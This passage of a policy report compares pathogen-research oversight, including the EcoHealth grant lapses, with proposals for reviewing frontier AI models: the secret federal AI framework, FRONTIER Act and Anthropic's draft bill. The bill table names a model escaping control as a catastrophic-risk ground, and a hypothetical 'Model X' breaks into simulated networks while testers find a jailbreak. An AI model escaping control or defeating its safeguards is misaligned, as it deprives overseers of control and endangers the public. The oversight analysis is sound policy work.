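Even someone who accepts all four reasons could have expected HHS to publish the reviewers' fields of expertise, the standard it used for each criterion, and every decision with a short explanation.

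### Fixes in pathogen review

ASPR's web page on the four reviewed projects is the most direct fix for the secrecy around the reviews. It gives the outcomes and describes in general terms how the review group considered risks and mitigation plans, but it leaves out the group's reasoning.

A second change applies to local committees. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions it funds for recombinant or synthetic genetic work to post their biosafety committees' minutes as soon as the committees approve them. The minutes are supposed to record the committee's reasons, including its assessment of risk. NIH also began publishing the rosters of all active committees registered with it.

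The rosters weaken the case for total anonymity, because these local committees approve some of the same kinds of experiments. But a local committee handles a lot of routine work and attracts less anger than a small national panel on pandemic viruses. If minutes are published, a committee that expects hostile readers may also record less in them. Two universities could both satisfy NIH with minutes that differ greatly in usefulness.

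For the central review, the July 2026 policy relies on the ITPRB's named members and annual public report. As of early December 2026, neither a list of members nor a report appears to have come out, and the first report is unlikely before late 2027. If the government names members, it also has to protect them from the threats in other ways, for example by keeping their home addresses and contact details private and paying for security when a member needs it.

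### The unpublished AI framework

P3CO's criteria were public, but HHS kept secret how it applied them. The White House has withheld even the rules of the August 2026 federal AI framework. The June executive order lets officials tell developers the classified threshold for a covered model "as appropriate". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the order does not classify the framework itself.

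The government at first gave little reason for withholding the framework beyond its own discretion. A White House official told Axios that having unclassified material "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported the next day in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

Twenty-eight organizations called for the framework's release on September 9, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needed the full text because its members were working on their own AI legislation.

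Secrecy also causes practical problems for developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one, or what submitting it would mean. Conner noted in October that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to the British institute, which tests many of the same models.

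Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It sued on September 1, and its *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to order expedited disclosure. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public should not trust it blindly.

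In mid-September the government produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it. The administration still declined on October 30 to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

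The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by the AI news site Bot Mutiny.

| Records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
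| A draft executive order of May 24, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. It says the names in them come from confidential customer lists that companies provided for national security purposes. Publishing a list of organizations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would also show thieves where to look for the model.

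The government's argument for withholding all seven pages of the framework is much weaker. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, so this claim goes further than the official's remark in August about unclassified material. Some passages may describe the classified threshold, but the law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, and the government says it can separate nothing. The order called for the framework to include rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. It is hard to see how publishing an application procedure or a nondisclosure rule would endanger the country.

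One privilege the government claimed protects advice that officials give before a decision. It may not apply here, because the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The government might answer that the framework was still a draft, which is how Forlini described the version that companies reviewed on August 4. The government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to overcome. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of November 6, and the framework still appears to be unpublished as of early December.

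The index, which took a lawsuit to obtain, lists messages about trusted partners from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the rules for doing so. P3CO's critics never had a comparable list of documents with dates, lengths and reasons for withholding each one.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that CAISI would probably continue testing models and sharing results within the government.

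The center had not resumed publishing by November, three months after the White House declared the framework complete. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, according to ABC News.

Officials may worry that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills would show criminals which model to use and for what. This concern would justify delaying the publication of test transcripts and descriptions of unfixed flaws. A two-page summary giving the model's name, the dangers tested and the general result would carry much less risk, especially if anyone can already try the model.

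### Redactions in METR's assessment

The company under review can also keep information secret. METR's November 2026 assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic had given METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

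That argument deserves more weight than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy. If AI research is already moving faster than safety work can follow, a public account of how one company sped it up could make the problem worse everywhere. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. Readers can't tell which motive a company has, and it may have both.

Even so, the METR assessment is far more open than a P3CO review. The public knows who did the work, what they measured, what they concluded and that some evidence was redacted. But readers must still take METR's word on the most important evidence. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted version could check that evidence and publish a short statement on whether it supports the conclusion.

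Redactions that protect a company's competitive lead should also expire. A research technique that gives the company an advantage today may be common knowledge a year later, and then nobody gains from hiding it.

### A disclosure scheme in three tiers

In most of these disputes, people treat publication as all or nothing. A review body could instead decide who sees each item based on who needs it and what harm its release could do. The public would get enough information to judge the process. Congress, GAO and inspectors general would get enough to check individual decisions, and reviewers with security clearances would see everything relevant.

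Suppose a developer submits a hosted model, Model X. In tests, it breaks into six of ten simulated company networks without human help, and the testers find a jailbreak that defeats its safeguards. The body recommends 30 days of access for selected partners, followed by general release once the developer has fixed the safeguards. The table shows who would see what.

| Subject | Public | Congress and auditors, in addition | Cleared reviewers only |
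|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Criteria, procedure, deadlines and the kinds of danger tested | The exact capability threshold | Test questions and answers |
| Reviewers | Fields of expertise, employers, conflicts and the name of the official who signs the decision | All names | Individual remarks and draft opinions |
| Result | The recommendation, its conditions, the main reasons and any dissent | The score of six in ten and results for each test | Full transcripts of the break-ins |
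| Jailbreak | That testers found a serious weakness, and later whether the developer fixed it | A general description and the repair record | The working method |
| Partners | How many, and from which industries | Their names | Records of how they used the model |
| Company secrets | A list of what the body withheld, with reasons | The evidence behind each redaction | Details of training methods and code, where the review needs them |

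P3CO lacked the middle tier. With a right to see the reviewers' names, GAO could have checked their qualifications and finished its audit without publishing the names or exposing anyone to threats. Congress could likewise have read the AI framework while the argument about publishing it continued.

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the test answers and the working jailbreak stay in the last column. If a congressional office leaked everything it had on Model X, the developer would be embarrassed and some partners might become targets for thieves, but the leak would not give anyone instructions for defeating the safeguards.

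Four rules would keep items from drifting toward the most secret tier:

1. The body publishes an index of withheld items with each decision, so that nobody has to sue for one.
2. The developer may ask for secrecy, but the review body decides and records a reason for each item.
3. Every restriction has an end date. The description of the jailbreak could come out 90 days after the repair, and a competitive secret after a year, unless the body renews the restriction in writing.
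4. The body publishes its recommendation when the model is released. If it advises against release, it publishes within six months, even if the developer has dropped the model.

The six months in the last rule are a compromise. News of a bad review could damage a company before it has a chance to fix the problem, and might reveal a secret product to its rivals. Leaving out the company's name would not help much, because so few developers build frontier models that competitors could usually guess which one it was.

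## Giving the review legal force

Even a careful, well-argued recommendation from a review body can be ignored if nothing obliges the people it reviewed to follow it. American pathogen review gets most of its force from conditions on federal grants. A laboratory that doesn't need the grants can usually decline the conditions, and almost no frontier AI developer needs them.

### Conditions on federal money

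The HHS group that reviewed proposals under P3CO had no power to enforce its advice. According to GAO, the National Security Council decided while the 2017 guidance was being prepared that only the agency funding the research could attach conditions to it. NIAID attached conditions to its awards for the two bird-flu projects, and GAO found that they matched the group's recommendations, including extra reporting requirements.

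Conditions written into the terms of a federal award don't bind projects that have no such award. OSTP officials told GAO that they had focused the guidance on federally funded research because they understood that the government paid for most experiments of this kind. Neither they nor National Security Council officials could say how much of the work was privately funded.

The Federal Select Agent Program's registration rules and staff background checks apply regardless of who funds the work. GAO found no other HHS program that oversaw privately funded institutions. HHS cannot license a private laboratory that works only with pathogens outside the program's list, and may not know the laboratory exists.

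The SARS hybrids that CDC listed in 2021 show how much oversight can depend on goodwill. CDC concluded that an escaped hybrid could cause a public health emergency, but the agency had learned of the planned experiments from an official who volunteered the information. A less forthcoming institution might have finished the work before CDC heard of it.

GAO had suggested a partial remedy in 2009, when it asked the White House to put one body in charge of regularly assessing the country's high-containment laboratories. The White House disagreed and never did so.

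### The sanctions in the 2026 policy

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 states in its first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all DGOF research in the United States. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later seek grants or contracts. A company that never plans to apply can disregard the warning. Even the Risky Research Review Act, whose board would have to approve high-risk proposals, works through federal funding.

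Institutions that take federal funding face much heavier penalties than before. An agency may immediately revoke a violator's current funding and bar the violator from federal life-science funding for up to five years. A researcher has 24 hours to report that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and failing to recognize and report the change can bring the same penalties.

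A five-year ban could close a university's laboratories, including many that had nothing to do with the violation. Agencies may therefore hesitate to impose the full term on a large medical school, and researchers may come to expect them not to. Shorter bans would be easier for agencies to impose, so the threat of one would be more believable.

The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Recipients must confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which is one of the things a plaintiff must prove under the act. A university that knowingly signs a false attestation could then owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If a court counted all of a $2 million grant as lost, the university could owe $6 million before penalties. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's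 behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false has a financial reason to report it.

This threat has limits. The act covers deliberate lies and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest misreading of an unclear definition. In a 2016 case about a Massachusetts clinic, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it material. If agencies learn of violations and keep paying, defendants will cite that as proof that compliance didn't matter. The policy gives agencies until January 16, 2027, to put these terms into their awards.

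### Which levers could reach AI developers

OSTP's assumption about federal money would not hold for frontier AI, because private companies pay for almost all development. The main AI bill in Congress imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and a company that spends that much will not change its release plans to get a research grant. A government that wants review to bind these companies needs a means of enforcement other than funding.

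| Lever | How it works | Who or what escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Agencies buy only from developers that submit to review | Developers that can do without the contract |
| Licensing | Releasing a model without consent is illegal | Developers outside the country's reach |
| Court orders | A judge halts a particular model | Dangers that nobody can prove in time |
| Liability | The developer pays for the harm it causes | Harm too large to pay for or too hard to trace |
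| Market access | Only developers that comply may sell in the territory | Developers that don't need the market, and weights people have already copied |

A government can usually start using its purchasing power without a new statute. In April 2026, California set up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. It covers only those vendors, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that standards adopted for one purpose can quickly shape what the wider market expects. A federal contract could also include the same kind of term as the new pathogen awards. A developer that falsely certified having submitted its models for review would then risk triple damages under the False Claims Act, though only in proportion to the size of the contract.

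Liability gives developers a reason to test even without a reviewer, because they could be sued. But it compensates victims only after the harm is done, and even a very large company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability may do more when combined with review. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks that most companies join to become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. A developer that skipped the federal tests and later caused harm might then have to explain to a jury why it skipped them.

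Only licensing and market-access rules can hold back every release in a country until reviewers reach a decision. Both normally require legislation, and Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any power to license.

### What the states and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that covers the model's intended uses. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in that report. A large developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

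Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. None of the three states appears to require official consent before a release, so a California developer could publish an honest but alarming report and release the model the same day.

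The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Compliance is a condition of access to the European market, so the act also applies to American companies that want European customers. But a developer does not need the Commission's consent before releasing a general-purpose model.

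### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Anthropic privately circulated a rival text, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the rival text's main provisions.

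The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of increasing duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or at release. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and have at least $50 million in revenue must also publish a risk framework and hire an auditor every year. Those that have spent $10 billion and have at least $5 billion in revenue must retain a licensed evaluator, which judges whether their safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of their models to outweigh the catastrophic risk.

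| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a license from the Commerce Department, which checks their independence and methods and can revoke it | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the department asks |
| Grounds | An "imminent catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
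| Burden of proof | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing; a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | The department must persuade a judge who owes its opinion no deference |
| State law | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

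Both bills let a developer release a model without the government's consent unless the government acts to stop it, so the government bears the burden of proof. Under P3CO the applicant bore that burden, because a proposal that left the reviewers unconvinced got no funding. If the tests on a new model are inconclusive, the developer could release it under either bill, but not under a rule that required approval.

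**Evaluators.** Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this one of the main objections to the draft. The Gujarat experiment supports the prediction, but it also suggests that licensing alone won't solve the problem, since the auditors there had certificates. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers hire their own evaluators. It adds an incentive that Gujarat lacked, because an evaluator loses its license if a developer it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored.

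The bill weakens that incentive by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries they cause through willful misconduct. The protection should persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it also lets a careless evaluator avoid paying damages for such harm, though the evaluator could still lose its license.

**Power to block a release.** The two texts differ most in speed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a 90-day final order by then. Together, the two orders could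 stop a model for up to 135 days, and the Secretary can renew the final order by making new findings.

The fine for violating an order is up to $10 million a day. A developer that barely qualifies for the top tier averages about $4.6 million a day in revenue, so the maximum fine would exceed its revenue. The bill's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would take about a fifth of that developer's revenue, but only 2 percent for a company with ten times the revenue.

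Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to make its own case to a judge, separately from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft's caution is an obvious response to what happened in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models without publishing its reasons. A judge would have asked for those reasons. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. Both explanations can be true, but a rule written by one company after one bad experience may still be a poor fit for a real emergency.

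The FRONTIER Act deals with the same problem by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, so another letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it cited that risk. An administration could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both replace the parts of state law that deal with frontier AI risks, while leaving child-safety laws alone. The Commerce Department could update the FRONTIER Act's federal rules. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, the department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Both would leave states little room to experiment, and California's experience is one of the few sources of evidence about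 what such laws achieve.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some measures Anthropic would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

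### Free speech objections

Under the First Amendment, American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication, which lawyers call a prior restraint. If releasing a model counts as speech, an approval rule is a prior restraint. The pathogen regimes mostly avoided this problem because they put conditions on grants for experiments and left scientists free to publish.

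The best precedent for developers is mathematician Daniel Bernstein's dispute with the government in the 1990s over Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote. The government required a license to export it, and Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing the work. A federal district court agreed that the program's source code was speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cautions that the case never reached the Supreme Court and sets no binding precedent.

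On one view, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably doesn't protect model weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads as an argument. Similarly, a skyscraper has both a structure and a style, and a city can regulate its fire exits without censoring the architect. Critics answer that the comparison fails because a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so its working parts and its expressive parts are the same. The text people produce with a model is probably their own protected speech, and readers have a right to receive it.

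Mark and Scher conclude that an approval rule could survive even if a court decided that models are speech. Courts allow some licensing systems if the procedure protects the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on the censor and required a short fixed deadline and a quick decision by a judge. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, so the optimism Mark and Scher show about such rules deserves some caution. But a legislator can follow the *Freedman* requirements whether or not the paper is right about weights.

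Anthropic's draft fits those requirements well because the government has to go to court before it can stop anything. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to legal challenge because a developer cannot ask a court to review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, though the developer can challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. An approval rule that made developers wait indefinitely for an answer would be even harder to defend. A rule that tests whether a model can break into computer networks is also easier to defend than one that examines the political content of its output.

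Classifying AI research, as the government classifies nuclear weapons research, would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think courts would treat it as a ban on publishing ideas, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### Objections from administrative law

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. An agency that claimed the power to approve AI models under an old statute would probably lose, which is why Mark and Scher think approval needs new legislation. No court applied the doctrine to the June directive against Anthropic, because the government lifted the directive within weeks.

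A statute would give the review legal authority but would not make rulemaking fast. Agencies normally have to propose a rule, collect comments and answer them. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its first regulations, and if developers released 20 frontier models a year, about ten would come out in that time. Mark and Scher consider this mismatch the largest obstacle to approval rules. Congress can reduce it by writing the basic test into the statute and letting the agency update technical methods quickly. The FRONTIER Act does some of this, since its emergency powers do not depend on finished regulations. But the department can only raise the Act's computing threshold, not lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

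A developer might also argue that a refusal takes away, without a fair hearing, something it was entitled to. Mark and Scher regard this risk as negligible, provided the law specifies when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. The FRONTIER Act gives developers the right to a hearing and to see the government's evidence, which should answer most such complaints.

### The case against mandatory approval

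Opponents of approval can accept that some models are dangerous and still object to delaying every model. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, one of them is dangerous, and each waits 30 days for consent. The public loses a combined 19 months of use of the harmless models so that reviewers can catch the dangerous one. Some of those harmless models would have helped hospitals and banks repair software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. An emergency power would delay only the models that officials have reason to believe are dangerous.

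This argument is strong if the government can spot a dangerous model from outside and withdraw it in time. It fails for open weights, which nobody can recall, and it is weak for dangers that show up only in tests developers are free to refuse. The review also causes less delay if it runs alongside the developer's own final tests.

**Advantage to large firms.** Many costs of review are the same for every applicant. A $10 million evaluation would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company earning $5 billion and 20 percent from one earning $50 million. The larger company could also afford to hire former officials who knew what the reviewers wanted. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a reasonable way to limit this advantage, because they require only the largest developers to use a licensed evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI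 supports the plan. Its support doesn't look like an attempt to burden smaller rivals, since OpenAI would face the heaviest duties. But tiers based on spending leave a gap for a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A public fund that paid for small developers' evaluations would close that gap without favoring large developers.

**Release moving abroad.** A developer refused approval in the United States might release its model from another country, and American users could download foreign open models regardless of American law. Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers may be unwilling to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency, which could split the American and foreign AI industries. A civilian reviewer would make that objection easier to answer.

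The threat to leave is less convincing from the largest American companies. Their customers, staff and data centers are hard to move, and a law based on market access would still apply to anything they sold in the United States. The FRONTIER Act covers models that a developer makes available in "interstate or foreign commerce", so moving the launch to London would not by itself avoid it. The main weakness of any national approval rule is foreign open models. If one is as capable as the American model reviewers are holding back, the delay hurts the American developer and protects almost nobody. An approval law could allow for this by having reviewers consider what is already freely available, much as the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information people can easily find elsewhere.

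## Checking compliance after approval

Approval usually comes with conditions, such as a limit on what an experiment may produce or a duty to report unexpected results, and someone has to check that the project meets them. In pathogen research, the best-documented failure of such checks involves a grant that NIAID made in 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people.

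### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The project studied coronaviruses in Chinese bats and the risk that they would infect humans. NIH awarded it about $3.7 million between 2014 and 2020. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, led the work and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which ran the laboratory experiments at issue. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute, so federal grant rules made EcoHealth responsible for monitoring it.

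COVID-19 was first identified in Wuhan, which is why auditors and Congress examined this grant so closely. Their findings do not establish where the pandemic came from. According to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, NIH said it did not believe the disputed experiments were associated with the virus that causes COVID-19. Democrats, the minority on the House Select Subcommittee investigating the pandemic, wrote that the Republican inquiry had produced no tangible evidence that work under the grant led to the virus. Neither statement rules out an accident involving other work, and The Nation (2024) described the pandemic's origin as still an open question.

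### A stop rule that the grantee proposed

In May 2016, NIAID staff read EcoHealth's latest progress report and thought some of the work might fall under the funding pause on gain-of-function experiments. The work involved chimeras (hybrid viruses) that resembled the SARS and MERS viruses. The staff gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether the pause applied.

EcoHealth answered that the chimeras were very unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop experiments with any chimera whose growth exceeded a set benchmark or that grew better in human airway cells, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. In July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply, but required EcoHealth to stop and send in its data if any chimera's growth exceeded that of the virus it was built from by more than one log (a factor of ten). The award notice, as quoted in HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), left out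 the test in human airway cells, which was arguably the more direct sign of danger to people.

Emails showed that NIH let EcoHealth write the oversight language for its own research, according to The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021). An applicant is a sensible source for a first draft because it knows what its experiments can measure. But NIAID erred by adopting the draft without specifying how to measure viral growth, when in an experiment to measure it, or how quickly EcoHealth had to report.

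The condition also changed from one award notice to the next.

| Period | Condition in the award notice |
|---|---|
| June 2016 to May 2017 | Stop the experiments and send NIAID the data if growth is more than ten times the parent virus's |
| June 2017 to May 2018 | None, because NIH left it out by mistake |
| June 2018 to May 2019 | Notify NIAID immediately if growth is more than ten times that of wild strains; further work may need HHS review |
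| Renewal from July 2019 | None, because NIAID decided that P3CO did not apply to the new work |

HHS maintains that the rule still applied in the year the notice omitted it. But the 2018 wording no longer required an automatic stop, and it changed the virus used for comparison.

In July 2018 NIAID reviewed the grant again under the new P3CO framework and decided not to refer it to HHS, so the HHS review group could not examine the stop rule. The inspector general's auditors did not judge the science behind NIAID's decision, but they recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were following the institute's instruction to send doubtful cases to its internal committee.

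### The late progress report

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due at the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 3, 2021. HHS policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline. The earliest request for the report that the auditors found was from July 2021, although NIH's online system marked the report as a draft until EcoHealth submitted it.

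EcoHealth told the auditors that its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, but that the system locked them out after NIH renewed the grant that month. It said NIH did not return its calls, and it took the renewal and the silence as signs that it had complied. NIH's logs recorded no lockout, and they recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days over the next two years. Daszak had also given a simpler explanation in an October 2021 email, which was that EcoHealth had assumed the renewal made the report unnecessary. Lauer (2021), the NIH official who finally asked for the report, explained that a renewed grant still needs a report on the last year before renewal. One reminder from NIH in October 2019 would probably have cleared this up.

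Missing paperwork was a wider problem at NIH. In a separate audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had not received 81 of the 109 audit reports its foreign grant recipients had to submit.

The late report described mice infected with chimeras. According to NIH, some chimeras killed substantially more of the animals and showed a more than tenfold increase in viral activity, so EcoHealth should have reported the result at once. EcoHealth disagreed on two grounds:

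- It said it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it sent to NIH in April 2018 and discussed by phone that July without hearing any objection.
- It said the experiment had counted copies of the viral genome, which can come from dead or incomplete virus, and had not measured live virus. The difference appeared only early in the experiment, and the number of mice was small.

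NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely than not described different experiments. If EcoHealth is right that they described the same experiment, NIH had the result for more than three years without acting on it, which is not much better. The argument about genome copies is scientifically reasonable, but the rule was meant to let NIAID consider such arguments before the work went any further. The auditors agreed with NIH that a yearly report is not immediate notice, but they also found that NIH had never defined immediate notice.

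### The notebooks in Wuhan

In November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files, which could have shown whether there was one experiment or two. EcoHealth had no copies. It forwarded NIH's letter to the Wuhan institute and a second one in January 2022. It never received the records. House investigators noted that Daszak had passed on the letters without explicitly asking for the notebooks. Daszak testified that EcoHealth was not required to have access to them.

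Federal officials have given conflicting accounts of what the contract allowed. The inspector general reported that EcoHealth's agreements let it examine and audit its subcontractors' records. HHS cites NIH's finding that the Wuhan agreement lacked the required clause on access.

A clause might not have helped by the time NIH asked for the notebooks. NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute 18 months earlier, in April 2020, so neither NIH nor EcoHealth had money left to withhold. EcoHealth argued that political tension between the US and China had also shut down communication with the Wuhan scientists. But its staff had met those scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, and could have collected copies of the notebooks as the work went along.

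### Sanctions that came years later

NIH's first attempt to punish EcoHealth failed on procedural grounds. In April 2020 it terminated the grant "for convenience", which was not a valid ground under the department's rules, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. EcoHealth appealed, and in July NIH reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter. NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part in the project in August 2022, and required EcoHealth to report twice a year and have its remaining subcontractors inspected every six months.

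In a January 2023 report, the inspector general faulted both organizations and concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research. The inspector general also questioned $89,171 in costs, such as bonuses and salaries above NIH's limit. EcoHealth repaid the money but disputed some of the items and noted that the sum was only about 1 percent of its awards. NIH accepted the recommendations and promised to define "immediate notification" within 90 days, but the HHS Office of Inspector General still lists that recommendation as open.

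HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. In May 2024, more than four and a half years after the missed deadline, it suspended EcoHealth, which still had three active NIH grants. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

Daszak had told Congress that EcoHealth's public work with Chinese scientists made it a target for speculation and misinformation. EcoHealth's board dismissed him shortly before the final decision. It also offered to appoint an independent monitor and stop research on recombinant viruses. The HHS official who decided the case thought these changes came too late to be believable.

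### What the 2026 duties leave open

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 gives researchers and institutions three duties that bear directly on these failures.

| Duty | What it would have changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Halt work that may have become DGOF research | Brought back the automatic stop that NIH dropped in 2018 | The researcher decides when the duty applies and helps write the project's risk plan |
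| Report such work within 24 hours | Replaced "immediately" with a deadline | No official has to look for a report that never arrives |
| Review the risk plan at least once a year | Given someone a chance to notice the missing condition in 2017 | The institution reviews itself, and a partner may hold the only records |

The 24-hour deadline applies only to work that may fall in the banned category. If an approved project merely becomes riskier, the researcher must halt it and notify the agency, but the policy sets no time limit. It also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. A partner laboratory could have a worrying result for months before the lead researcher hears of it.

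The ban on funding research in countries of concern would probably exclude a partner in Wuhan, but a laboratory elsewhere could still keep the only copy of its notebooks. The ITPRB's random audits will not catch this, because they cover projects declared unrestricted, not whether approved projects comply. The policy also sets no deadline for imposing its penalties, so an agency could again take years.

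Parker told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2024 that that year's policy depended heavily on willing compliance and came with no resources to carry it out. The 2026 policy has much heavier penalties but still relies mostly on institutions to report themselves. Agencies could fix part of this problem cheaply by assigning one official to track due dates and holding back the next payment when a report is 30 days late.

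### Changes that should reopen an AI approval

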